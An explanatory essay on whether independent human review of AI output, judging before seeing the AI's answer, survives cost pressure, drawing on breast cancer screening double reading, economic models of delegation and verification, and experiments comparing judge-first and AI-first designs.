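# Can human oversight that judges before seeing AI output survive pressure to cut costs?

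## Double reading and the ways AI can be added to it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system produces before an organisation acts on it. Often the person sees the AI's answer first and then accepts or corrects it. In other arrangements, the person first records a judgment without seeing the AI's output or anyone else's opinion, and that judgment is compared with the AI's afterwards. The reason to judge first is that a person and a machine can catch each other's errors only if neither has copied the other. The drawback is that the person has to do the whole task, and organisations usually deploy AI to reduce that labour.

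Breast cancer screening provides unusually full evidence of this tension. European programmes had two people read each X-ray long before today's AI. They record the cancers they find and miss, and several have now tried replacing one reader with AI.

### One mammogram, two readers

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts. Screening programmes use mammograms to find cancers early in women without symptoms. In double reading, two trained readers each assess the same mammogram, and a further decision settles any disagreement. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), a Norwegian paper, describes double reading as the standard in most organised European programmes.

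*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes how Norway reads screening mammograms. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the woman returns for routine screening two years later. If either gives a 2 or more, the two discuss the case and bring in a third radiologist if they cannot agree. They then dismiss the case or recall the woman for further tests. Over the programme's first 20 years, about 70 of every 1,000 mammograms went to discussion and 38 led to recall, and doctors found cancer in about 6 women. About 2 more women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is a cancer that the last screening did not detect and that was diagnosed before the next one.

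Arbitration here means any step that settles a disagreement between readers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes 46 English centres, of which 13 gave disputed cases to a third reader and 33 to a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to keep recalls down. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers a Dutch region that had no arbitration, where one reader's suspicion was enough for a recall.

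In the United States, by contrast, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. An American clinic that buys AI therefore has no second human read to eliminate, and no second radiologist's independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

Programmes adopted double reading to raise sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. They paired it with arbitration because recalling women whenever either reader suspected cancer would bring many more healthy women back for tests, according to the evidence document behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). The Commission's experts pooled three studies and estimated sensitivity at 83% for double reading with arbitration or consensus and 75% for single reading, or roughly one more cancer found per 1,000 women. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and all three studies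 used X-ray film, which digital images have since replaced.

In Dutch digital screening, the first reader's recalls found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. The second reader, who could not see the first opinion, added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers. The benefit of the second reading depends partly on how many of these extra cancers would ever have harmed anyone. They were more often low-grade, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been overdiagnosed.

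It also depends on how much money and reader time the second read takes, and the time may matter more. Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth going to the radiologists, so dropping the second reader would not have saved that programme much. The more common complaint is that experienced readers are scarce and second reads take them away from other work.

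### Why independence matters

A second reader helps only where the two readers' errors differ. In Norway they often do, as one of the two radiologists had scored 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers that screening found as normal. But both radiologists had scored 735 of 911 interval cancers as normal. Not all of these were mistakes, since many tumours are invisible or absent at the time of screening, but the second read added nothing for them. In another 117 cases, at least one radiologist had raised a suspicion that was then dismissed in discussion, so arbitration can discard a correct warning that independent reading produced.

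If the second reader knows what the first one thought, their errors start to overlap. Anchoring is the psychological term for the influence of an initial figure or opinion on a later judgment. Radiologists call a mistake that one reader passes on to the next an alliterative error.

Cooper and colleagues looked for this in the records of 1.1 million women. English screening software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader, who is then called "blinded". Only 34% of the women had a blinded second reader. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and in 33.0% if not. When the first reader had passed the mammogram as normal, blinding made almost no difference to the second reader's decision. That may be because about 95 mammograms in 100 are expected to be read as normal, so a first opinion of "normal" tells the second reader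 very little.

It is harder to show that this influence does harm than that it exists. When two readers agree on a recall, the case can skip arbitration, so a second reader who adopts the first reader's opinion can also remove a later check. Yet Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in cancers detected between blinded and unblinded centres. Their comparison is weakened because the first readers, whom blinding could not have affected, recalled fewer women at the blinded centres too, so the centres probably differed in other ways. They cite a Dutch comparison, from a programme without arbitration, that found higher sensitivity with blinding (83% against 76%).

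The first reader's opinion has more influence when that reader is more senior than the second. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screenings in which the second reader began without the first reader's opinion but could choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than they were. Again, there was no measurable drop in the number of cancers found.

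When AI replaces the first reader, the second reader is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. This resembles anchoring on a colleague's reading, but it also comes from trusting the output because a machine produced it.

The two readers in double reading are less independent than the term suggests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five British services, four of which let the second reader see the first reader's opinion. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same was true of the Swedish programme used as the comparison in MASAI, the large randomised trial of AI in screening. A trial that finds AI as good as double reading may therefore have compared it with two readers who were not fully independent.

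### Five ways to add AI

Reviews usually sort the ways of adding AI to double reading into three groups. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists them as independent second reader, triage and concurrent overlay. To examine who judges first, it helps to distinguish five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the human can see while judging | Human reads that remain |
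|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra reader | Two humans | No AI output until double reading is over | Two, plus a review of cases that only the AI flagged |
| Reader replacement | One human and the AI, separately | No AI output | One, plus further human reading where the two disagree |
| AI triage | The AI | Varies: no marks, or the AI's marks and score | None, one or two, depending on the score |
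| Concurrent reading | Human and AI together | The AI's marks or score throughout | Unchanged: one in the US, usually two in Europe |
| Safety net | The human | No alert until the human has called the case normal | Unchanged, plus a second look after an alert |

Using AI as an extra reader adds work for radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation with 10,889 women in which the AI's opinion was withheld until the ordinary readers and arbiters had finished. The AI then flagged 1,345 mammograms that they had not recalled, about one in eight of the total, and radiologists had to look at all of them again.

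Reader replacement saves less than half of the readers' labour. When Kelly and colleagues simulated it on British records, human reads before arbitration fell by 46% and arbitration reads rose by 60%. Total reader time fell by 32%. The remaining reader's independence also ends at arbitration if the arbiter can see both earlier opinions. The 2026 study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* kept both human readers, but they too worked without the AI's result only until the consensus meeting, where they had access to it.

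In some versions of AI triage, nobody reads the lowest-scoring mammograms, and in others the highest scores lead straight to recall. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every case. Cases scored 1 to 7 on the AI's 10-point scale went to one radiologist without AI marks, those scored 8 or 9 went to one radiologist with marks, and those scored 10 went to two radiologists with marks. Even without marks, a radiologist is not fully independent of the AI, because knowing that only lower-scoring cases get a single reading reveals something about the AI's score before the radiologist looks at the image.

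A safety net alerts a reader only when that reader has called a case normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious. An extra-reader design instead sends the case to a new review after double reading has ended. In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the software provided a safety net and also labelled mammograms as normal when it was confident. If a reader can see a "normal" label before judging, that feature works as concurrent reading.

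Reader replacement, the extra reader and the safety net are all second-reader designs, unlike triage and concurrent reading. In a second-reader design, the AI's output appears, or counts, only after the human has recorded a judgment.

### Number, independence and effort

Cost-cutting can reduce three things in human oversight: the number of human judgments made on each case, their independence (whether each person judged before learning what the AI or a colleague thought), and the effort, meaning time and attention, behind each one. A programme can lose any of these and keep the others. An English centre that lets the second reader see the first opinion still pays for two reads per woman, but the second is less independent. A scheme that replaces one reader with AI pays for only one human read, which can still be fully independent.

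"AI as second reader" can mean that a human reads first, without seeing the AI's result, or that the AI has taken the second human's job. In reader replacement both are true, so a description that stresses the first can leave people unaware that a human has been replaced. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, use "independent second reader" for schemes in which the AI's reading replaces the second human's whenever it agrees with the first human's. They estimate that these schemes would cut human reading by about 40%. GEMINI's researchers call nearly the same scheme "triage". In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI reads first and a human who can see its result reads second, so a human still reads every case but not independently of the AI.

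Managers can count reads from a staffing roster, but it is harder to verify that the reads were independent. The English software records whether the first opinion was hidden, but in the Scottish records de Vries and colleagues could not tell which second readers had chosen to look at it. Effort is even harder to verify because reading time, its obvious measure, is ambiguous. When GEMINI's radiologists re-examined the cases that only the AI had flagged, they spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of them and recalled under 1% of that group. They recalled nearly a third of the few cases that took two to five minutes. The radiologists may have rushed, but the quick cases were more probably easy, since the most common reason for dismissing a flag was that nothing notable had changed since the previous mammogram. A log of reading times alone will therefore not reliably identify nominal review, which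 is human review that formally takes place but is too fast or too deferential to change outcomes.

Simulations of replacing a radiologist with AI also leave out changes in effort. They take a decision that a radiologist made when a colleague was also going to read the mammogram, and assume that the radiologist would have decided the same way with AI as the other reader. de Vries and colleagues acknowledge this limit in GEMINI. Coolen and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own single-reading figures, since their first readers always knew that someone else would look. Radiologists might read more or less carefully with AI in place of a colleague, and old records cannot show which.

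Official rules mostly concern the number of readers. Britain's National Health Service requires two human readers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and advise against a single reader supported by AI. The experts rated the certainty of the evidence for both AI recommendations as very low. The European guidance on reader independence has weakened. Earlier guidelines recommended blinding the second reader, but Cooper and colleagues note that the version current in 2021 dropped this except for research studies.

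In May 2026, ten Italian scientific societies suggested a form of triage in which AI decides which mammograms get two human readers and which get one, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. Their document also advises against replacing the second reader with AI. A mammogram that the AI assigns to single reading would have one human reader under either policy. Under triage, though, the AI scores the mammogram before that person reads it, and the score determines that there will be no second reader.

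## What economic theory predicts about costly human checks

Once an AI system can produce an answer without human help, the organisation running it can save money by dropping the independent human read. Economists weigh the wages for that read against the errors it prevents. But an organisation that looks only at its own accounts counts only its own losses from an error, which may be far less than the total harm to everyone.

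### When an operator keeps the read

Call the hospital, screening programme or company that deploys the AI the operator. An operator that minimises its own costs keeps an independent human read when:

*AI errors the reader would catch × harm per error × share of that harm the operator bears > labour cost of the read*

Better AI shrinks the first term, and weak liability shrinks the third. Unobservable effort works less directly, because a manager who cannot tell a careful read from a careless one may pay for a careful read and get a careless one. The read then catches few errors, and an operator who looks at the results will correctly conclude that dropping it would lose little.

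*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single worker, who can do a task unaided, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. In the model, the value of checking is the AI's error rate, times the chance of spotting an error, times what the worker personally gains from redoing the task, minus the cost of checking. With the default figures and a worker of middling speed, spotting every error is worth 2.8 units when the AI is right 65% of the time and 0.4 units when it is right 95% of the time.

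In this model, a small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing the whole task to accepting the AI's output unchecked, because the worker does best by delegating either always or never. For people who are poor at spotting AI errors, results can get worse as the AI gets better, even though everyone acts rationally. The sudden switch depends partly on a simplification, and it becomes gradual when Huang and colleagues make delegation more costly the more a worker relies on it.

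They also show how real data would fit the model, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Alone, the clinician got 17 cases fully right and took 173 seconds per case. With the AI, the clinician got 15 right and took 117 seconds per case. The AI alone got 14 right. One clinician's results cannot establish a general pattern, but many operators might accept a similar time saving of about a third without noticing the slight drop in accuracy.

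### A worked example

In this invented example, 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. The AI misses 12 of the 60 cancers (20%), and a human reading alone misses 25%. A cancer counts as found if either flags it.

Suppose the human reads independently and finds the 12 cancers the AI missed no harder to spot than any others. The human then misses a quarter of them, so 3 go undetected. If the human instead sees the AI's result first and defers to it on half the cases, the human accepts the AI's "normal" for 6 of the 12 and misses a quarter of the other 6, so an average of 7.5 go undetected.

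If an independent read takes 30 seconds and a deferential one 16, independence costs 14 extra seconds per woman, or about 39 hours in all. It finds 4.5 more cancers, at about 8.6 hours each. The cost per cancer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cancers the AI misses | Left after an independent read | Left after a half-deferential read | Extra hours per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
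| As above | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| AI misses 10% | 6 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 17.3 |
| AI misses 5% | 3 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 34.6 |
| AI misses 20%, and the human misses 60% of the same cancers | 12 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 16.2 |

Each time the AI's misses halve, the cost of finding one more cancer doubles. Shared errors have a similar effect, as the last row shows, and they are likely in practice. In Norway, both radiologists had passed most of the later interval cancers as normal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) centers its theory on the overlap between the human's information and the AI's. It also studies "correlation neglect", in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information when both rest on the same evidence, and so take agreement with the AI as stronger confirmation than it is.

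In the first row, the deferential read finds 4.5 more cancers than no human read, at 9.9 hours each, while the full independent read finds 9 more, at 9.3 hours each. An operator free to choose would therefore pay for the independent read or for no human read. This result is fragile because it reverses if a deferential read takes less than 15 seconds. The example also leaves out false alarms. An independent reader would probably disagree with the AI more often, and each disagreement needs arbitration.

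### Who saves the hours and who bears the missed cancers

The operator saves the 39 hours, but the women whose cancers it misses bear most of the harm, through later diagnosis and harder treatment. Whoever pays for that treatment bears some of the rest.

If a reader's hour costs €150 and a missed cancer does €50,000 of harm, both again invented figures, the operator spends about €1,300 to find each extra cancer, far less than the harm to society from missing it. But the operator gains only if it expects to bear more than about 2.6% of that harm, through compensation, treatment costs or lost reputation. If the AI misses only 5% of cancers, this break-even share rises to about 10%. An operator whose liability stays the same may therefore keep the read with a mediocre AI and drop it with a good one, even though the read is still worth its cost to everyone else.

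The operator's share of the cost of a missed cancer stays low for several reasons. The cancer may not be found until a year or more later, and because many tumours were invisible at screening, a woman may be unable to prove that a human would have seen hers. A private clinic that only sells the screening can also leave the cost of late treatment to others. A national health service that pays for both screening and treatment has more reason to keep the human read.

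Stronger liability would raise the share, but lawmakers have not always pursued it. According to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), the European Commission proposed a directive to adapt civil liability rules to AI and later withdrew it. It also matters who is liable. Huang and colleagues assume that an institution usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so the worker checks less than the institution would like. Making the reader personally liable narrows that gap but does little to change the incentives of the operator, who still decides how many cases the reader has to get through in an hour.

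A regulator can also take the decision away from the operator, as Britain's National Health Service does by requiring two human readers. Such a rule protects the number of reads but cannot ensure that each reader makes a real effort.

### Why a reliable AI weakens human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) provides the standard model of this problem. A firm must choose among projects whose payoffs nobody knows at first. An employee can investigate, and is more likely to learn the payoffs by working harder, but the employee finds effort burdensome. An AI learns the payoffs with probability E, at no extra cost. The firm first decides whether the employee or the AI has the final say. The employee then chooses how hard to work, knowing how reliable the AI is but not what it has found. The employee and the AI pool their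 findings only after that.

If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The employee therefore works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E) × b, where b is the employee's gain from the project they like best. If the employee has the final say, the figure is (1 − βE) × b, where β is the fraction of that gain the employee would still get from the AI's choice. Since β is at most 1, the employee works at least as hard with the final say as without it. Under either arrangement, effort falls as E rises, which Athey and colleagues call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

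In Athey and colleagues' simplest worked case, with the AI in charge, the employee's effort equals 1 − E, where E is the AI's chance of success. Suppose the firm and the employee want the same things. Without an AI, the employee makes full effort and always finds the best project. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the employee's effort drops to 0.5. The AI then finds the project in 50% of cases and the employee finds it in half of the rest, so together they succeed 75% of the time, and the firm would have done better without the AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have.

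That case is extreme, because few people working alone are right every time and because the firm pays nothing for the employee's effort. Athey and colleagues also prove that the firm always prefers a better AI if the employee's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the employee's aims differ enough from the firm's. Only measurement can establish how strongly effort responds in a real workplace.

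In the model, the employee reduces their effort before seeing anything the AI has found, simply because the AI is likely to have an answer. The same could happen in second-reader designs. Hiding the AI's output from a radiologist prevents copying, but the radiologist still knows that a good system is reading the same image and could read it less carefully as a result, even while working fully independently.

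*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) links this result to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. It argues more broadly that as AI makes doing the work cheap, human verification becomes the scarce and expensive part. If so, the labour on the right-hand side of the keep-or-drop condition would become more conspicuous in an operator's budget.

Paying people to judge for themselves is an obvious remedy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of effort divided by the stakes. If effort costs 1 and a right answer is worth 10 more than a wrong one, the person will defer to an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are.

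Holstein and colleagues then tested bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted images after seeing an AI's suggestion. A flat bonus for every correct answer that participants worked out themselves reduced open acceptance of the AI's suggestion from 51% to 13%. But participants also chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer more often, up from 17% to 45%, and overall accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, though participants also described choosing "solve" without real effort to collect the money. A bonus paid only for images on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 65.3%.

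Participants could game the flat bonus because they had already seen the AI's answer. Recording the human judgment first prevents this, but in screening there is an easier way to avoid checking. In the worked example, a reader who marked every mammogram normal without looking would be right 99.4% of the time. Only the 60 cancers would reveal this, and a single reader sees few of them in a year. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checking helps when the institution can observe it, but checking is hard to observe in screening.

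### Why experience may not show which is better

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, shows how an operator can leave a person in charge of an AI for a while and still not learn which of them is right more often. The paper models someone like a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, which patients need a biopsy. The doctor does not know whether the machine is better or worse at this than a human. Only a biopsy reveals whether the machine was right about a patient, so the doctor's opinion of the machine does not change when a patient goes home without one.

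The doctor's evidence about the machine therefore depends on whether the doctor already trusts it. A doctor who trusts the machine does a biopsy only when the machine recommends one, and so sees its false alarms but never its correct decisions to leave a patient alone. If the disease is rare, most of even a good machine's recommended biopsies turn out to be false alarms, and the doctor's trust falls. Eventually the doctor goes back to relying on their own judgment. The biopsies then test the machine's negative answers as well as its positive ones. If the machine is more accurate than the doctor, the results show it, and trust recovers until the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that below a certain frequency of disease, the doctor never resolves their doubt about a better machine.

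When the disease is common, the doctor may make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better, because it still raises many alarms that turn out to be right.

The thresholds depend on how accurate the machines are. Suppose a better machine would catch 80% of cases and raise false alarms for 5% of healthy patients, while a worse one would catch 70% and raise false alarms for 8%. The formula in de Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs then implies that doubt about the better machine never ends if fewer than about 18% of patients have the disease. In the screening example, the figure is 0.6%.

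ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* presents the theory as an alternative to "algorithm aversion", the idea that people overrule machines because they inherently distrust them. A person can keep overruling a good machine simply because they never see the evidence in its favour.

In the same model, a doctor who decides without the machine, and only afterwards compares its answers with the biopsy results, does eventually learn which kind of machine it is. Independent human reading can supply such evidence in screening, as long as the human's suspicion alone is enough to get a woman tested. An operator that drops the independent read to save labour therefore also loses a way to find out whether dropping it was safe.

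Real programmes have sources of information that the model leaves out. Staff in a screening programme can learn about women they sent home from records of interval cancers, though this information is late and incomplete. The model's doctor also considers only the current patient and never orders a test to learn about the machine, whereas an organisation could set aside some cases for that purpose.

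### When dropping the read is efficient

An operator that bore all of the harm would still drop some human reads. Readers' time is scarce in screening, and it can do more good elsewhere if the AI rarely errs or if the reader would miss the same cases as the AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for finding such cases. For each level of AI confidence, they compare how often people who see it are right with how often the AI alone would be right. Where the AI alone does better, automating is the most accurate policy. A person who weighed the AI's estimate perfectly could never do worse than the AI, so automation is more accurate only when people make mistakes in using that estimate.

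The researchers applied the method to fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, shown with OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when its estimate fell below 33% or rose above 69%, they did worse than if they had simply followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

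A second stage compared policies directly:

| Policy | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People judge everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People judge everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% |
| AI judges confident cases; people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI judges confident cases; people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

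Having people judge only the uncertain statements, with the AI's estimate shown, cut average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Keeping their judgment independent by hiding the estimate made no statistically clear difference to accuracy on these statements, where human judgment was worth paying for.

People contribute less as the AI improves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. Letting people decide every statement after seeing the AI's estimate would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%.

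Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors reach a similar conclusion about radiologists in a 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They report that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored how much it overlapped with their own. They argue that unless those mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

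These results count against having a person review the AI's answer in every case. They are weaker evidence about designs in which the person judges first. Agarwal and colleagues leave those designs out of their main analysis, partly because people might report their judgments strategically. They do estimate that a statistical rule combining human and AI assessments would reach 75.3%, barely above their best policy. But that estimate uses answers from people who had already seen the AI's answers, so it doesn't measure how much blind judgments would have added.

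Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to screening. It gives a missed cancer and a needless recall the same weight, and rare errors barely change it. The 4.5 extra cancers in the worked example amount to 0.045 percentage points of accuracy, far too little to notice in a table like the one above.

The calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol also relies on human answers from 2024 and assumes that people would respond to a much better AI in the same way. An operator that has automated the cases where its AI is confident no longer collects human answers on them. To find out whether its cutoff for automating cases is still right, the operator would need a blind audit, in which people independently judge a random sample of all cases, including those the AI now handles alone.

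## Experiments on whether the human or the AI judges first

Agarwal and colleagues' main comparison leaves out designs in which a person judges first. Other researchers have tested such designs directly. Usually, one group sees the AI's answer together with the case, and another group sees the same answer only after recording their own. These experiments can show how strongly seeing the AI's answer early influences people, and whether judging first leads to better final decisions. However, they are short, and no real decision depended on the participants' answers.

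### How strongly wrong advice influences people

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. These figures show how far wrong advice can mislead experts, but an AI that gets 30% of mammograms wrong right after a perfect start would be unusual, so they don't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

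Later studies mostly found similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. In those studies, incorrect advice often lowered performance, though experts were less likely to follow it.

People sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without copying it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong AI suggestion gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who never saw the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the AI's answer prevents few errors where people tend to make the same mistakes on their own.

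*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested making people decide before they see an AI's advice. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", design features that push people to think before they accept an answer. Other forms reveal the AI's answer only on request or after a delay. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results as showing that people who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice, but that cognitive forcing also reduced their trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it. In one other early experiment, making a provisional prediction improved performance only marginally, and in another the order made no detectable difference.

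### Expert radiologists who judged first

Those early participants were members of the public, but Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, which was considering using both orders in practice. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and could then revise their answers. The answer key was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The researchers deliberately favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

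| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
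| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. The AI was almost equally confident about findings just below and just above it, but flagged only those above it. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if they saw the flag at once, and 11 points more likely if they had judged first. The order mattered much less for findings that needed urgent care, where the two groups agreed with 67% and 65% of the AI's flags.

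Judging first did not make the final diagnoses more accurate overall. It seems to have led the radiologists to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes but also fewer of its correct answers, though the experiment was too small to measure either effect precisely.

The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they had initially disagreed with it. They also seemed less inclined to consult a colleague. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. A hospital that adopted the provisional diagnosis without arbitration could pay for a full human read and still leave most disagreements unexamined.

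The similar reading times are weak evidence that judging first adds no time. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six. With so few participants, judging first could actually add or save more than a minute per image.

The provisional step made the AI less popular. Radiologists who judged first found it useful less often than the other group did. That difference could be chance (p = 0.11), but it grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to as much as 30 on the last five. On a seven-point scale, those who judged first rated the AI 2.5 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Some radiologists who were reluctant to use the tool again complained that it did not fit into their normal work.

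A design that users find less useful is easy to drop even if it takes no extra time. A manager who removed the provisional step at Mars would please the radiologists and see no fall in overall accuracy. No one would notice the lost protection without separately checking the cases in which the AI was wrong.

### When people change their first answer

Other clinicians revise their answers far more readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they then accepted the AI's in 79% of those. Of the recommendations they accepted, 96% were correct. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct only 32% of the time. Seeing the AI's output led them to correct 384 errors and abandon 46 correct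 diagnoses.

One likely reason for the gap between 5% and 79% is that the ear clinicians had much more to gain from the AI. The veterinary radiologists were judging findings on which experts often disagree, and their AI was only a few points more accurate than they were. Recording a judgment first therefore does not determine how a disagreement with the AI will be resolved. Final answers can depend heavily on the AI even when the first answers were independent of it, so an organisation that wants to compare human and AI errors has to keep the first answers.

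The best evidence that judging first can help comes from an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned them to judge before seeing AI advice, see the advice first, or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and the other half contained a deliberate but plausible error.

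When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first got 53.5% of answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. The trainees who judged first did about as well as trainees who had no AI. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Trainees who judged first were still willing to revise their answers, and in about a fifth of the cases with good advice they changed a wrong answer to the right one.

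At face value, these percentages imply that judging first improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the AI's advice is wrong. But the experiment's estimate of the effect when the advice is correct is imprecise. At the pessimistic end of Yan's confidence interval, that threshold would be above 40%.

A review of 52 clinical studies was less favourable to judging first. Its abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reports that clinicians benefited more from AI when they saw its output alongside the case than when they judged first. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the result is compatible with Yan's. If an AI is usually right, following it more closely will raise people's average accuracy, even if they also copy more of its mistakes. As AI improves, judging first can therefore look worse on average while still protecting against the errors that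 remain.

### When the AI has seen the human's answer

An AI can also anchor on a human's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases in an hour, along with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. Graders scored the diagnoses, the supporting reasoning and the proposed next steps.

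Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, while those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so it does not show which order is better overall. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

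Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the judge-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% more than the AI-first average.

These physicians did not share the veterinary radiologists' dislike of judging first. About 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, which probably made them more favourable to it. But this AI also gave them more feedback on their first answer, including a critique of each diagnosis and a summary of where the two analyses agreed and disagreed. A design like this might survive better than one that only asks people to reopen a finished diagnosis.

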